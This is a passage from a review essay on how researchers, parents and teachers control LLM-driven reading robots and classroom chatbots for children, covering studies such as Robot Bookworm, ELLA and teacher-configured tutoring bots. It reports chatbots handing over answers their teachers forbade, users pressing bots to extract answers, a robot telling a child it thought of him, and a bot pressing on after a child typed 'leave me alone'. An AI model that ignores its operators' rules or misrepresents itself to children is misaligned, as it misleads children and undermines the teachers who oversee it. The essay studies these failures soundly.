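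More generally, the validator may share the writer's blind spots. If one model both writes and scores the lines, the flaw that led it to write a remark unsuitable for a ten-year-old may also lead it to score that remark highly. Malnatsky and colleagues cite a survey by Gao and colleagues (2024), which found that scores from prompted LLMs correlate strongly with human judgments. This is encouraging, but correlation measures overall agreement. With 1,960 acceptable lines and 40 bad ones, an LLM could closely match human ratings of how lively the acceptable lines are and still miss most of the bad ones.

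The team could estimate how many high-scoring lines are unsuitable by having a moderator read a random sample slowly. If she read 200 and found nothing wrong, the team could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of the high-scoring lines were unsuitable. That could still mean some 30 bad lines among 2,000, so one clean sample is weak reassurance. But reading the sample would take only a tenth of the time needed to read everything closely, and it would give the team a measurement instead of a guess. The moderator would need to know the books, however, or she would also miss problems like the one with Wendy.

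When all children hear the same script, a single complaint can remove a bad line for every child. Personalised lines also lose part of this advantage. With Leo, a complaint about one child's line doesn't fix any other child's. But the team has every line on file, so after a complaint about Wendy, it could search for other questions about endings and check those before the next week's talks.

### What the children reported

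Malnatsky and colleagues report favourable preliminary results. Children found the talks interesting, helpful and thought-provoking, and were enthusiastic about continuing to talk about books with a robot. They also felt that the conversations were about them personally, although the LLM had only a few details about each child and summary-level knowledge of the child's book. The design therefore seems to have solved the problem it was built for.

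The paper contains no figures on whether the children read more or understood more of what they read. VU Amsterdam had announced that the researchers would monitor motivation and comprehension, but Malnatsky and colleagues leave the full findings to another paper. When Rudenko and colleagues cited the project in March 2026, they still called its findings preliminary.

The results for Minnie are a reason to wait for those figures. HealthDay's *Your Kid's New Reading Buddy Could Be a Robot* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 24 children aged ten to twelve to read for two weeks with either the robot or a paper guide. The children who had Minnie seemed to enjoy it more, and they said that they wanted to read more and were getting more out of their books. But both groups spent about the same time reading, and the Minnie group's reading time fell moderately over the two weeks.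 Twenty-four children are too few to settle much, but if Leo's pupils behaved the same way, we could learn little from their enthusiasm about how much they read after Leo left.

Favourable summaries can also leave out children who didn't enjoy themselves. Linköping University reports that some of the Swedish pupils found their robot boring because it had no arms and couldn't move, while others found it scary and thought it was staring at them. Leo may have done better because it has arms and can move, but some of the hundred children were probably unimpressed too.

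The children's favourable report that they felt "known by robot Leo" needs a second look. In the sample conversation, Leo tells a boy called Jip that when Peter flew to Neverland, "I thought of you, Jip". Leo had not thought of him; a program had matched his profile with a book summary. Malnatsky and colleagues label the line as personalisation based on the robot's memory of the child, so it is a deliberate part of the design and not an LLM error. It probably makes the talk warmer and may help a reluctant reader open the book, but it also encourages a ten-year-old to believe that a robot thinks about him during the week.

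None of the six criteria covers whether Leo tells the truth about itself, except perhaps "accuracy". Rudenko and colleagues want to measure this separately, because small children expect a robot's words to fit what they can see of it. When the researchers asked their chatbot whether it liked being a robot, it denied having feelings and then claimed to enjoy talking with the child. A moderator could cut such claims from Leo's lines in an afternoon if the designers wanted them removed.

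### What a prepared reply can't take up

Leo sounds attentive in the sample conversation. When Jip says he loved the flying and wishes he could do it too, Leo replies, "I know, right?" and asks where Jip would go first. Jip would look for hidden treasure in a jungle, which Leo calls "a perfect adventurer's choice". Malnatsky and colleagues mark both replies as pre-generated, meaning they were prepared before Jip spoke. They fit because Jip gave the sort of answer the script was designed for.

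"I know, right?" would sound odd if another child had said that the flying was boring or that heights make her feel sick. If a boy had said he would fly to the hospital where his grandmother was, Leo might have told him that this was a perfect adventurer's choice. Leo next says "Speaking of treasure" to Jip and asks about Captain Hook, which seems to pick up what Jip has just said. If that line was also written in advance, it fitted either by luck or because the script had a separate branch for children who mention treasure.

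Moderators can make such failures rarer by choosing replies that suit almost any answer. "Thank you for telling me" works for an answer about the jungle or the hospital. But the more answers a reply suits, the less it has to do with what the child said, and a child who gets three such replies in a row may notice that nobody is listening. Speech recognition often mishears children, though, and prepared replies that don't depend on the child's words have the practical advantage of being unaffected by those errors.

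Checking every line in advance considerably limits dialogic learning, which depends on reciprocity. Leo can prompt a child with questions that may well get her thinking, but it can't expand her answer, because that would take a sentence written after she has spoken. She influences the conversation mainly through her profile. Leo collects her preferences, and the LLM can use them when it fills the gaps in the script for later talks.

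One way to make Leo more responsive while still checking every line in advance is to prepare several replies for each point and have software choose among them. Suppose Leo responds to the child at three points in each talk, and the writers want five replies for each point. If every reply leads back to the same next question, a talk needs 15 lines and 400 talks need 6,000, three times the number the moderators already could not read closely. If each reply leads to a different continuation, a talk needs 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 lines, and 400 talks need 62,000.

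In *Keeping the Conversation on Track*, Anita Vrins proposes letting an LLM handle some of this during the conversation. She accepts that pre-scripted dialogue keeps children safe, but she wants a robot that can follow a child's interests and cope with a change of subject. She regards both abilities as key to keeping children engaged and willing to come back. The robot would estimate a child's interest from the child's language, suggest a topic to continue with, and hold a short conversation about it using an LLM prompt adapted to the child. Vrins describes the aims of the research but gives no results.

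The robot's estimate of a child's interest could most easily go wrong. A child who answers "yes" and "dunno" may be bored, shy, tired or unsure of her Dutch. If the robot treated short answers as a sign of boredom, it would keep moving shy children on to new subjects and give them less time than talkative ones to find their words. It could also drop a subject for being difficult when the teacher had chosen it for that reason. Designers could limit the damage by listing the topics that the robot may move to and those it must return to.

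With such a list, people would still set the goal and the range of topics, while the LLM would decide how long to stay on each topic. This gives the LLM only a little control as long as the robot speaks lines checked in advance. Vrins's short conversations would give it more, because the LLM would write its side of them live, without even a quick check by a moderator.

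## ELLA, live replies inside a frame set by parents and researchers

Leo, the robot in Robot Bookworm, couldn't build on what a child had just said, because people had checked all its lines in advance. Antony and colleagues gave up some of that checking so that their robot, ELLA (Early Language Learning Agent), could reply live. ELLA comes from Johns Hopkins University and teaches new words to children aged four to six at home. It tells a short story, asks three questions about it and responds to whatever the child says. Parents chose the words, researchers fixed the form of the stories and the order of the questions, and an LLM wrote the responses while the child waited.

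### From a parent's word list to a live reply

The team arrived at this division after interviewing seven parents and five educators and holding twelve workshops in families' homes. The first prototype told stories of about 350 words, each teaching three new words, and interrupted them with questions. One early story, set in space, introduced the moon, craters and gravity together, and some questions required children to imagine what would happen without gravity. The children had trouble following, so the team cut the stories to about 200 words with one new word each and moved all the questions to the end.

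Before the robot arrived, parents picked four words their child didn't know and listed their child's favourite themes, such as ponies, trucks or Minecraft. GPT-5, an LLM, then wrote the stories from the researchers' instructions. Every story had to introduce its characters, give them a problem and solve it. It also had to use the target word at least three times and explain it in simple language. The child could not appear as a character.

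GPT-5 then added three questions. The first asks only whether the child enjoyed the story, so she can start with something easy. The second asks about an event that involved the target word. The third invites her to use the word to talk about her own life, for example by naming an adventure she would like to have.

The researchers read every story and prepared question before any child heard them. For example, they removed a request for Jason (all the children's names are pseudonyms) to demonstrate a somersault, because he might have hurt himself.

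Once the child spoke, a different model, GPT-OSS 120B, took over and wrote two follow-ups to each of the second and third questions. If an answer suggested that the child didn't understand the word, the instructions published by Antony and colleagues required the LLM to pick one of three teaching strategies at random. Suppose ELLA asks how big an enormous treasure chest is, and the child says she doesn't know. Under "co-participating", the robot gives part of the answer, perhaps that the chest might be bigger than a car, and invites her to continue. Under "reducing choices", it asks whether the chest is bigger or smaller than a basketball. Under "eliciting", it gives a hint that leads towards a particular answer. If the child already understood the word, the LLM had to use an "extension", a further question that gave her another chance to say the word.

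Llama Guard, an LLM that classifies text as safe or unsafe, screened these replies. When it flagged one, GPT-OSS wrote another. Antony and colleagues found nothing unsafe or inappropriate in the logs.

However, the LLM doesn't seem to have followed the instruction to choose at random. During the home trial it reduced the choices 364 times, co-participated 86 times and elicited 32 times, whereas an even draw would have given each strategy about 160. Nobody chose this imbalance, and it may have worked against the researchers' aim of getting children talking, since a child can answer "bigger or smaller?" with one word. An easy fix is to have an ordinary program draw one of the three strategies at random and pass it to the LLM.

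### Eight days in ten homes

Ten children had ELLA at home for eight days each. At four stories a day per child, the researchers had 320 stories to check, or about 64,000 words, which takes four or five hours at ordinary reading speed. For 10,000 children, checking would take over 4,000 hours unless families shared stories. The children heard an average of 13.9 stories each, with a range from 4 to 30, so more than half of the checked stories went unheard. Some of this waste is unavoidable because nobody can know beforehand how many stories a child will want.

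After the eight days, the children recognised an average of 2.8 of their four words in a picture test, up from about 0.2 before the trial. By Antony and colleagues' count, the children also said 29 of the group's 40 words aloud during sessions. Some children used their words outside the sessions too. Jason called himself "frisky" when he was excited about building a toy, and used "clumsy" when it fell to pieces in his hands.

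These results come from ten children, with no control group and no later test of whether the children remembered the words. The team made the vocabulary test for the study, using GPT-5 to generate the items, and modeled it on the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, in which a child hears a word and points to one of four pictures. If ELLA's test also had four pictures, lucky guesses don't explain much of the gain. Children who knew 24 of the words and guessed at the other 16 would guess about four correctly and score about 28.

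The missing control group is a bigger problem, because the parents were teaching too. They had chosen the words, and they had a daily diary for noting whether anyone had heard the child use one. While reading a book about a girl who kept trying to ride a bike, one of Sarah's parents asked her what that was, and Sarah answered "perseverance" and "gumption". Parents given only a list of four words and a diary might have taught their children some of the words without a robot.

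Even if ELLA taught the words, the live replies may have contributed little. Each story used its word about seven times and explained it, so a recording of the stories might have worked nearly as well. Antony and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children of this age learned about equally well from a robot, an adult and a tablet over two sessions, though they strongly preferred the robot. To find out what the live replies add, researchers would have to give some children the same stories and questions with prepared replies.

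One result does seem to favour live conversation, as children said about one word more per turn in the second half of the trial than in the first. But the researchers had told families that full sentences would help ELLA respond properly, and parents were asked in the printed manual to remind their children of this. Some parents coached full-sentence answers at first and later heard their children give longer answers unprompted. The longer answers may be good practice for the children, but they may also be an adjustment to a machine that has trouble with short ones.

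### When the robot mishears

The breakdowns Antony and colleagues report came largely from problems with speech recognition and turn-taking. ELLA responded to some correct answers as if they were wrong and missed others. It said goodbye to children who had asked for another story. It interrupted children and handled their interruptions badly. Background noise made these problems worse because the software couldn't tell one speaker from another. The manual warned parents that ELLA might mistake "yes" for "no" and shut down, and told them to switch it back on if that happened.

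Neither reading the stories beforehand nor giving the LLM better instructions could prevent any of this. The researchers had decided that a child who understands the word should get a further question and that a child who wants another story should get one, up to four a day. The program applied both rules to a transcript of the child's speech. If a girl says that the bear was clumsy but the transcript reads "the bear was home, see", the LLM follows its instructions and explains the word to her again. The safety filter lets the explanation through because it contains nothing unsafe. A stronger LLM might use the target word to guess what she meant, but not when the transcript is empty.

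Human control over live replies therefore depends on speech recognition, a component that has nothing to do with education. Recognition errors also make ELLA's records hard to interpret. Of the 682 follow-ups, 482 (71%) used a strategy meant for a child who hadn't understood the word, but we can't tell how often the child really hadn't understood and how often the software had misheard her.

People decide how long ELLA waits for a child to speak, though few parents would think to ask about it. ELLA allows up to ten seconds for the child to start. Once the child has started, 1.5 seconds of silence end the turn, or about half a second if the software classifies the sentence as complete. A four-year-old searching for a word can easily pause for longer than that. Isabella, who was six, was describing a roller coaster on which everyone was screaming when ELLA cut in to say that she loved big adventures.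 A longer wait might have let Isabella finish, but no single setting would have suited both her and George, who was four. He was already confused by the gap between his answers and ELLA's replies, and looked to his parents for help.

Even an accurate transcript can miss what a child is doing. Susan repeated answers that her older sibling whispered to her, and ELLA praised her. Sarah ran off to fetch a toy axolotl like the one in her story and called to ELLA to hold on, but the robot kept asking questions and told her it could see that she was thinking about the character's gumption. Its camera recorded the sessions for the researchers, but the LLM worked from text alone.

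Most of the children liked ELLA, but they didn't treat these failures as technical. Andrew, aged four, said he didn't like the robot because "she doesn't want to talk to me". On one day it had misheard his request for another story, and on the last day it had only a goodbye story for him. The researchers had presented ELLA as a "story buddy", and a transcription error helped make Andrew feel that this buddy had rejected him. They now suggest that a robot should say when noise is making it hard to hear, so that a child doesn't take the failure personally.

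Parents did much of the work of repairing interactions with the robot. They moved ELLA into a bedroom, hushed siblings, or sent them to play elsewhere. When Helen asked for another story and the robot shut down instead, a parent explained that it must be really tired.

The design lets the child decide whether to go on, so mishearing her "yes" also overrules her. This problem is easy to fix. Two large buttons would let her answer yes or no without speech recognition, or the robot could ask again before shutting down. But buttons wouldn't help with open questions, which are the reason for having live replies.

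### Mistakes by the people in control

It was reasonable for parents to choose the words, but they didn't always choose well. Several told the researchers that their children struggled to grasp some words, especially abstract ones such as "justice". "Sheriff" and "somersault" are easier to picture but seldom come up at home, so the children had few chances to practise them.

Abstractness alone doesn't explain which words failed. Five-year-old Natalie had both "justice" and "advocate" on her list. A friend who heard a story about "advocate" with her told his mother that when you advocate for someone, "you sort of stick up for them". A parent could hardly have predicted that "advocate" would work so much better than "justice".

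Antony and colleagues propose software that would show parents how well a word suits their child's age and how often the child is likely to need it, and suggest alternatives. Parents would still choose the words, but with knowledge that many of them lack. Letting them change words partway through would also help. In the trial, parents chose four words for the whole eight days, so a parent who noticed on the second day that "justice" wasn't working had no simple way to replace it.

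The researchers let some poor questions through as well. One asked Helen, who was six, whether she could think of something that is legal to do at home. It has the same form as the prepared questions, so someone on the team had probably read and approved it. The team was checking that questions were safe and suitable for children. This one is safe, but it makes little sense because almost everything a six-year-old does at home is legal.

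The instructions that Antony and colleagues wrote for the end of a story contain a mistake. The written rule is for the LLM to record that a child wants another story when she doesn't, although the worked example below it is correct. Nothing suggests that this mistake caused any of the failures in the trial. But a mistake in a rule can affect every child who uses the robot, just as a bad line in a script does.

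Checking stories in advance also rules out some stories that children reasonably want. Sarah asked for the next story to be about herself as a black mermaid. Her parents might have been delighted, but ELLA couldn't tell it because the day's stories were already prepared and the researchers had excluded the child as a character. Antony and colleagues would like future robots to offer a choice of themes during the session. The researchers could check stories on each theme beforehand, but they would then read even more stories that the child never hears.

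### Sentences a preschooler can follow

Even a robot that hears a child perfectly has to answer in a way she can understand. The kindergarten chatbot that Rudenko and colleagues tested managed this with its vocabulary but not with its sentences. Their measure of directness is especially relevant to live replies. If a child asks whether the robot can open the door, "Yes, I can" is direct, while "I'm still learning how to do that!" leaves her to work out that the answer is no. The chatbot seldom answered directly, although 76.5% of its responses kept mostly to the topic. Its replies were also aimed at the oldest children in the kindergarten, which was for ages three to six. A three-year-old would probably not know 57.3% of the words.

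The test left out much of what makes real conversations difficult. An adult played the child, each question was asked in isolation, and the questions were typed, so none could be misheard. ELLA's transcripts cover some of these difficulties and support the same conclusion as the test.

ELLA's designers had controlled sentence length more strictly by telling the LLM to speak in pieces of ten words or fewer, but their instructions let it spread one sentence over several pieces. ELLA told Andrew, who had a speech delay, that "confidence is like a brave heart that helps you try again". It then said that practice had made Mickey Mouse more confident, and asked what made Andrew feel brave. These three sentences have 13, 12 and 12 words. Four-year-olds typically speak in sentences of four or five words, according to the research that Rudenko and colleagues collected. Children understand more than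 they can say, so Andrew may be able to follow one twelve-word sentence, but three in a row are a lot for a boy who is already struggling to answer.

ELLA could also count words during the conversation and have the LLM shorten any sentence that is too long, much as its filter already sends back unsafe text. But rewriting takes time, and in the first workshops, when replies took about ten seconds, children talked over the robot or lost interest. The designers would have to decide how much delay to accept for shorter sentences.

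### Typed answers at a summer camp

Typed conversations, which don't need speech recognition, can show whether live replies have other serious weaknesses. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (Sharma, Sha and colleagues, 2026) studied such conversations at a two-week robotics camp in the United States. Nine children aged 9 to 13 were designing, building and programming robots for a "robot runway", a show for their families. Each spent about six minutes typing to a chat program that asked about their goals, plans and progress to get them to reflect on their work.

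Rules fixed the stages of the conversation, and the researchers wrote the main question for each. An LLM then judged whether the child's answer was relevant and detailed enough. If it was, the program moved on. If not, the LLM wrote a follow-up, up to a limit of three before the program moved on anyway. Unlike ELLA's LLM, this one determined whether the child got a follow-up.

The program agreed with the researchers' judgement on all but 13 of the 88 open answers, and nearly all its mistakes were accepting a thin answer such as "because". Of its 24 follow-ups, 9 drew a fuller reply. One child, asked what she had done that day, first answered "coding", then explained after a follow-up that she had programmed her robot to move and say word problems. Sharma and colleagues attributed four of the 15 unsuccessful follow-ups to a misunderstanding of what the camp was about and the other eleven,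 mostly with a single child, to a failure to respond to the child's mood.

In one misunderstanding, a child answered the question about her day with "your hair and your lashes". The LLM replied that this didn't seem to be about what she had worked on, but it was. The camp treated a robot's appearance as part of its design and had a separate station for it. The organisers had designed the camp to respect the children's cultures, and most of the children were Black. Several brought up their robots' hair, and one changed her plan from braids to a short ponytail with a crown of beads.

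By rejecting the answer, the LLM narrowed the organisers' idea of robot design to programming alone. People had set the goal and written every main question, but the LLM could still change the goal because they had let it judge what counted as an answer. Sharma and colleagues suggest giving the LLM the camp's teaching materials and descriptions of earlier robots. This should help with hair and lashes, but a child in an open-ended project will eventually do something the materials don't mention.

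The other kind of failure is clearest with a child who typed "leave me alone". The LLM answered that it was still there to help and asked for just one small thing about the day or the robot. The child later called the conversation boring and said that the robot kept asking the same thing in different words. The researchers had set a limit of three follow-ups to avoid frustrating anyone. But their rules let the LLM move on from a question only after a satisfactory answer or a third follow-up, and "leave me alone" was not a satisfactory answer. A rule that stops the questions when a child refuses would be easy to write, but the conversation's designers have to write it, because under these rules the LLM could not have ended the conversation even if it had recognised the refusal.

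## Teachers who write the chatbot's instructions

If an organiser of the robotics camp had wanted the chat program to accept hair and lashes as robot design, they would have had to ask the researchers to change its instructions. Some school chatbots let teachers change the instructions themselves. The teacher writes a configuration in ordinary language that sets the LLM's role, the purpose of the conversation and the rules to follow. The LLM then writes all its replies live, and no moderator checks them first.

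The evidence on how well this works comes from typed chatbots, so mishearing isn't a problem. The users were also older than ELLA's; some were pupils of about eleven to eighteen, and others were adults.

### Three layers of instructions

Colleague AI, an American company, offers schools a chatbot called the Classroom Teaching Aide. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, describe it as having three layers. The bottom layer is a general-purpose LLM, such as GPT-4o. The middle layer is a general prompt in which educational researchers tell the LLM to tutor schoolchildren by guiding their reasoning rather than giving them answers. The top layer is the teacher's own prompt for one activity, which she can write for the whole class or for a group, such as pupils still learning English.

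The teacher also writes an opening message. The pupils don't see her prompt, but they all see this message, and their conversations diverge once they start to answer.

A teacher's prompt might tell the LLM to act as a coach, ask one question at a time and keep its replies to a sentence or two. It might also require evidence from the text for every claim, and end the task once the pupil has two points to defend in class. These instructions cover the goal, the social structure and the dialogue structure, leaving only the wording and the live replies to the LLM.

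However, she controls only the top layer. Her prompt is only one part of the text that shapes each reply, along with whatever the pupil has typed, and it doesn't retrain the LLM. If the company replaces the model, the replies may change even though her prompt stays the same. Her prompt can also conflict with the middle layer. Suppose she wants a quick drill in irregular verbs, with the right form supplied after every mistake, but the general prompt has the LLM hold answers back. She can find out which instruction the LLM follows only by trying.

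Teachers who tried the Teaching Aide knew that the general prompt discouraged direct answers, but 18 of their 94 prompts repeated the rule. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the teachers didn't trust one prompt to be enough.

### On the topic but below the aim

In spring 2025, sixteen teachers in Washington state used the Teaching Aide with 878 pupils, who had 1,479 conversations with it. Nearly half of the conversations were in English lessons. Some teachers had pupils use it to prepare for a class discussion or rehearse a job interview, and others used it for a Monday check-in about feelings.

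GPT-4.1-mini, an LLM, judged the conversations. A researcher independently judged 50 of them and agreed with the model 87% of the time on the most important questions. By this measure, 71% of the conversations stayed fully on track, 28% did so partly, and under 1% strayed substantially from the teacher's task. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a report on developing the platform with secondary teachers, describes the conversations as adapting to each pupil while "staying aligned to the teacher's instructions", which is fair as far as the topic goes.

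It is less accurate about how hard the pupils had to think. Liu and colleagues measured this with education researcher Norman Webb's Depth of Knowledge scale, which sorts tasks into four levels by the kind of thinking they require. In 38% of the conversations, the highest level the pupil showed was below the level the teacher's prompt aimed at.

| Level the teacher aimed at | An example, using the goose book | Conversations | Below the aim | Average level reached |
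|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, recall | Say what the goose found | 67 | 0% | 1.6 |
| 2, skills and concepts | Summarise how the goose changes | 471 | 29% | 1.9 |
| 3, strategic thinking | Argue from the pictures that the goose was frightened, not greedy | 824 | 46% | 2.4 |
| 4, extended thinking | Compare how several books treat stealing, over some weeks | 0 | – | – |

The pattern in the fourth column arises partly because nobody can fall below level 1, while a pupil whose teacher aims at level 3 can fall short by one or two levels. It does not necessarily mean that aiming higher backfires. The last column, derived from the average gaps that Liu and colleagues report, shows that pupils' thinking was more demanding when their teachers aimed higher, although these were different classes with different tasks.

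It is also unclear how much of the shortfall the chatbot caused. A pupil who types "because he was sad" may be bored, or a slow typist. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research, involving no AI, in which demanding tasks became easier once the lesson was under way. They didn't give the same tasks to a class without the chatbot, so we don't know whether a teacher leading the discussion herself would have done better. They also didn't measure what the pupils learned.

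About 64% of the prompts had an explicit finish line, such as producing two points backed by evidence. With these prompts, the gap between the teacher's aim and the pupil's thinking was 0.22 levels smaller, after allowing for the level of the aim and some other features of the prompt. This is a sizeable difference, since the average gap was 0.39 levels. It makes sense because a pupil who knows what she has to produce is less likely to stop at the first plausible answer.

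But the teachers chose whether to write a finish line, and those who did may also have explained the task better aloud. In the same analysis, prompts that told the LLM to have pupils explain their reasoning were associated with a gap 0.20 levels *larger*. It seems unlikely that asking for reasons made pupils reason less, and Liu and colleagues suspect that teachers wrote this instruction for more demanding tasks. If hidden differences between tasks can produce that result, they can also account for some of the benefit of finish lines.

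Rules against direct answers had a clearer effect. The LLM gave a final answer in 7.7% of conversations when the teacher's prompt included such a rule, compared with 16.2% when it didn't. The general prompt already discouraged answers, so repeating the instruction seems to have helped.

Pupils' requests could work against the teacher's instructions. The LLM gave the answer in 26.1% of conversations where the pupil asked for it outright, compared with 12.5% where the pupil did not. This may be partly reasonable, since pupils tend to ask when they are stuck, many of the answers came after a long series of hints, and a good teacher also gives the answer at some point. But the LLM was deciding when to give it, even where the teacher's rule made no such exception.

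Scoring can easily miss such cases. GPT-4.1-mini recorded explicit breaches of the teachers' rules in 0.0% of conversations, but it also recorded final answers in 7.7% of the conversations where a teacher had forbidden direct answers. It may not have counted answers that came late as breaches, though a teacher who had banned direct answers outright might.

Two of the paper's six authors work for Colleague AI. The teachers volunteered, were paid, and met weekly with the researchers. Teachers who get only a login and a short video with the software may do worse.

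### An hour at a workshop

In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied teachers with much less preparation. At workshops in two American states, 27 middle school teachers heard a 20-minute introduction to a chatbot-building tool, then had about an hour to configure and test a bot. The tool has separate fields for the bot's purpose and rules, plus settings for its character and tone. Teachers also picked the LLM from a menu of six.

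Most teachers used the purpose field to state the topic and the goal, such as planning a life-science experiment. They used the rules field more to describe how the bot should teach. Fourteen teachers used it to limit what the bot could say, for example by forbidding it to answer off-topic questions. One had a bot speak as the Pharaoh of Ancient Egypt.

The researchers analysed one bot per teacher. They asked whether its replies responded to the message, kept to the character and tone, followed the rules, and served the purpose.

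| Criterion | Bots that passed, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Responded to the message | 24 |
| Kept to the character and tone | 22 |
| Followed the rules | 19 |
| Served the purpose | 16 |

The bots were therefore better at answering than at doing what the teachers had built them for. A teacher who tried her bot for a few minutes could easily think it worked, because its replies were fluent and friendly.

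An LLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the scoring. Two researchers first chose and scored 16 sample exchanges, one for each score from 1 to 4 on each criterion. They gave the LLM the definitions and the samples and had it score 58 exchanges. Its scores were identical to theirs in 77% of cases. The researchers then reworded the definitions and had the LLM score the same 58 exchanges again, which raised the agreement to 83%. The LLM then scored the full set, and a 3 or a 4 counted as a pass.

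They also calculated a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The weighting squares the difference between two scores, so scores of 1 and 4 on the four-point scale count as nine times as far apart as scores of 3 and 4. Kappa rose from 0.81 to 0.88. That is high, but the team had adjusted the definitions to fit those 58 exchanges, so agreement on the others may be lower.

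A bigger worry is the definition of serving the purpose, which gave full marks only to replies that covered everything in the stated purpose. If a teacher built a bot to explain the water cycle and the nitrogen cycle, a perfect reply about rain would cover only half the purpose. Riahi and colleagues themselves suggest that a broad goal is hard to reflect in a single reply. Some of the eleven failures may therefore be poor evidence of how the bot would have taught.

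All the messages came from teachers testing their bots. One teacher asked a water-cycle bot a question about the water cycle, which it answered, and then one on another topic, which it declined. A twelve-year-old is more likely to type "idk" or paste in the whole worksheet, so the pass rates could be higher or lower with real pupils.

### What a failure means

When a bot doesn't do what its teacher wanted, the LLM may have failed to follow a clear instruction, the instruction may have been too vague to follow, or the teacher may have picked a weak model. Each problem needs a different remedy, and writing better instructions fixes only the second.

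One teacher instructed a bot not to give the answer and tried it with two models from the menu. The teacher told the researchers that "the one model gave the answer and the other didn't". Since one model followed the instruction, the instruction was probably not too vague. The menu ranged from large commercial models to one with only 3 billion parameters, so the choice of model could make a real difference. But an LLM can respond differently to the same message twice, so the teacher would have to repeat the comparison several times to be sure that the model caused the failure.

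Two other teachers configured a bot to support open-ended reasoning step by step, but found that its replies didn't do this. The instruction may have been part of the problem, because an LLM could take "step by step" to mean that it should set out all the steps itself, which would leave the pupil with nothing to reason about. "Encourage critical thinking", another aim found in the configurations, is even harder to follow, because almost any question could count. "Ask for one piece of evidence before you give a hint" is more specific, and a teacher reading the conversation could see whether the LLM had done it.

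Riahi and colleagues don't report results for each model or say how many of the failed instructions were vague, so we can't tell how many failures each cause produced. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied the Teaching Aide) examined a larger collection of 900 conversations between adults, mostly college students, and 35 chatbots that their instructors had configured. The chatbots gave incorrect content in 10.1% of the conversations, broke a boundary set by the instructor in 16.6%, and skipped a required step in 53.8%.

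Weak models can't easily explain all of that. When the researchers exported the data in 2026, 30 of the 35 bots ran on Claude models, nearly all of them on Sonnet 4.6, which is far more capable than a 3-billion-parameter model. But the conversations go back to February 2025, so many presumably ran on older models. The instructions were also long, with a median of 500 words, and a bot that followed nine steps out of ten still counted as having skipped one. Some omissions may have been sensible, since a student who only wants to know when the essay is due shouldn't first have to state her learning goals.

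Even with these allowances, the figures support the reliability argument's premise that LLMs stray from planned conversations. They also show that a teacher can have full authority to instruct a chatbot without controlling what it says. A new classroom assistant might also disobey if she told him not to give pupils the answers, but she would probably overhear him, and he would be likely to remember after one correction. With a chatbot, she has to arrange ways to monitor what it says and to correct it.

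### Testing the bot before pupils use it

Before pupils use a chatbot, a teacher can look for failures by playing the pupil. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied how 87 higher-education instructors did this on Playlab, a platform for building chatbots. The instructors were taking an online course on AI that included lessons on evaluating its output. The *EduWild* team analysed many of the same conversations.

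The median instructor held three test conversations, and only 14% of the bots went through repeated rounds of testing and revision. For the bots that students and staff later used, the tests had covered 91% of the ordinary kinds of use. Users also tried to get round these bots, for instance by having them write an essay. Counting each method once per bot, there were 23 such cases, and the tests had covered only 6 (26%). Instructors apparently tested with a user in mind who wanted to learn. Users tried to extract answers from eight of the bots, but instructors had tested for this on only two.

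An instructor can't assume that a rule against giving answers will work without testing it. Of the failures in which a bot handed over the answer, 92% involved bots whose instructions already forbade this. That doesn't mean the rule is useless. A high percentage is expected because handing over an answer is most clearly a failure when the instructor has forbidden it, and in the Washington schools the rule was associated with about half as many final answers.

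Three tests are also too few to reliably find an occasional failure. If a bot gives away the answer in 7.7% of conversations, as the Teaching Aide did where teachers had forbidden this, a teacher who holds three ordinary conversations with it has a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need 38 to have a 95% chance of catching the failure at least once. If she instead presses for the answer every time, as a pupil in a hurry might, and the bot gives way in 26.1% of conversations, she needs only ten for the same chance.

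Xiao and colleagues found no link between how much instructors tested their bots and how often the bots later failed. With only 36 bots, they could have missed a modest benefit from testing, and instructors with more difficult bots may have tested more. The result also fits their explanation that instructors were testing the wrong things.

Several tools try to help teachers test their chatbots better. *A Piece of Theatre* (2024) describes one for teachers who design chatbots about cyberbullying. The teacher lists what pupils might do in a situation and gives examples of how the bot should react, without writing a prompt. During testing, the tool shows the teacher answers from simulated pupils alongside her own ideas. She could then see a kind of pupil she hadn't imagined, but the simulated pupils are also LLMs and may be more articulate than real ones.

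*PromptDecipher* (Koyama, Xiao and Stamper, 2026) builds on teachers' everyday practice of correcting work. The teacher picks a type of student, such as one who is struggling or off topic, and reads the bot's reply. If she dislikes it, she edits it into what the bot should have written. An LLM then infers what she wanted and proposes a change to the bot's instructions for her to approve. The tool reruns the tests the bot had already passed to check that the new instruction hasn't broken anything else. The teacher can't publish the bot until she has marked the test cases as passed.

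This requires less skill from the teacher but more of her time, and it puts another LLM between her and the bot. Suppose she deletes an answer and writes a question in its place. She may have meant that the bot should never give answers, or only that this pupil was close to finding this answer. The LLM has to infer which she meant, and she has to notice if it is wrong. Koyama and colleagues report no results yet from teachers using the tool. They planned to introduce it in a course for college instructors in autumn 2026.

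People other than the teacher can also help a bot follow her instructions better. The *EduWild* team added a fourth layer to ten of the bots and left the instructors' prompts unchanged. Before a conversation starts, an LLM lists what the instructor expects the student to do, and the bot refers to the list at every turn. The team also instructed the bots to introduce themselves, respect the instructor's limits, check their facts, keep their replies manageable and ask for one thing at a time.

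The researchers randomly assigned 200 college students, who played the intended users, to the original or the altered bots. On average, the original bots showed 1.41 of the six targeted kinds of failure per conversation, and the altered bots showed 0.49. The altered bots almost never asked several questions at once, which the original bots did in 28% of conversations. But they still skipped required steps in 32% of conversations, compared with 44% for the original bots.

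They also gave answers away too early in 9.8% of conversations, up from 6.0%. With 100 students in each group, this could be chance, but the *EduWild* team suspects it is a side effect, since a bot that has to be brief and ask fewer questions may get to the answer sooner. If so, the people who wrote the extra layer changed how much help students got, and the instructors could not have known this from their own prompts. A teacher should be able to read the layers beneath hers, even if she can't edit them.

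### Reading what pupils and chatbots write

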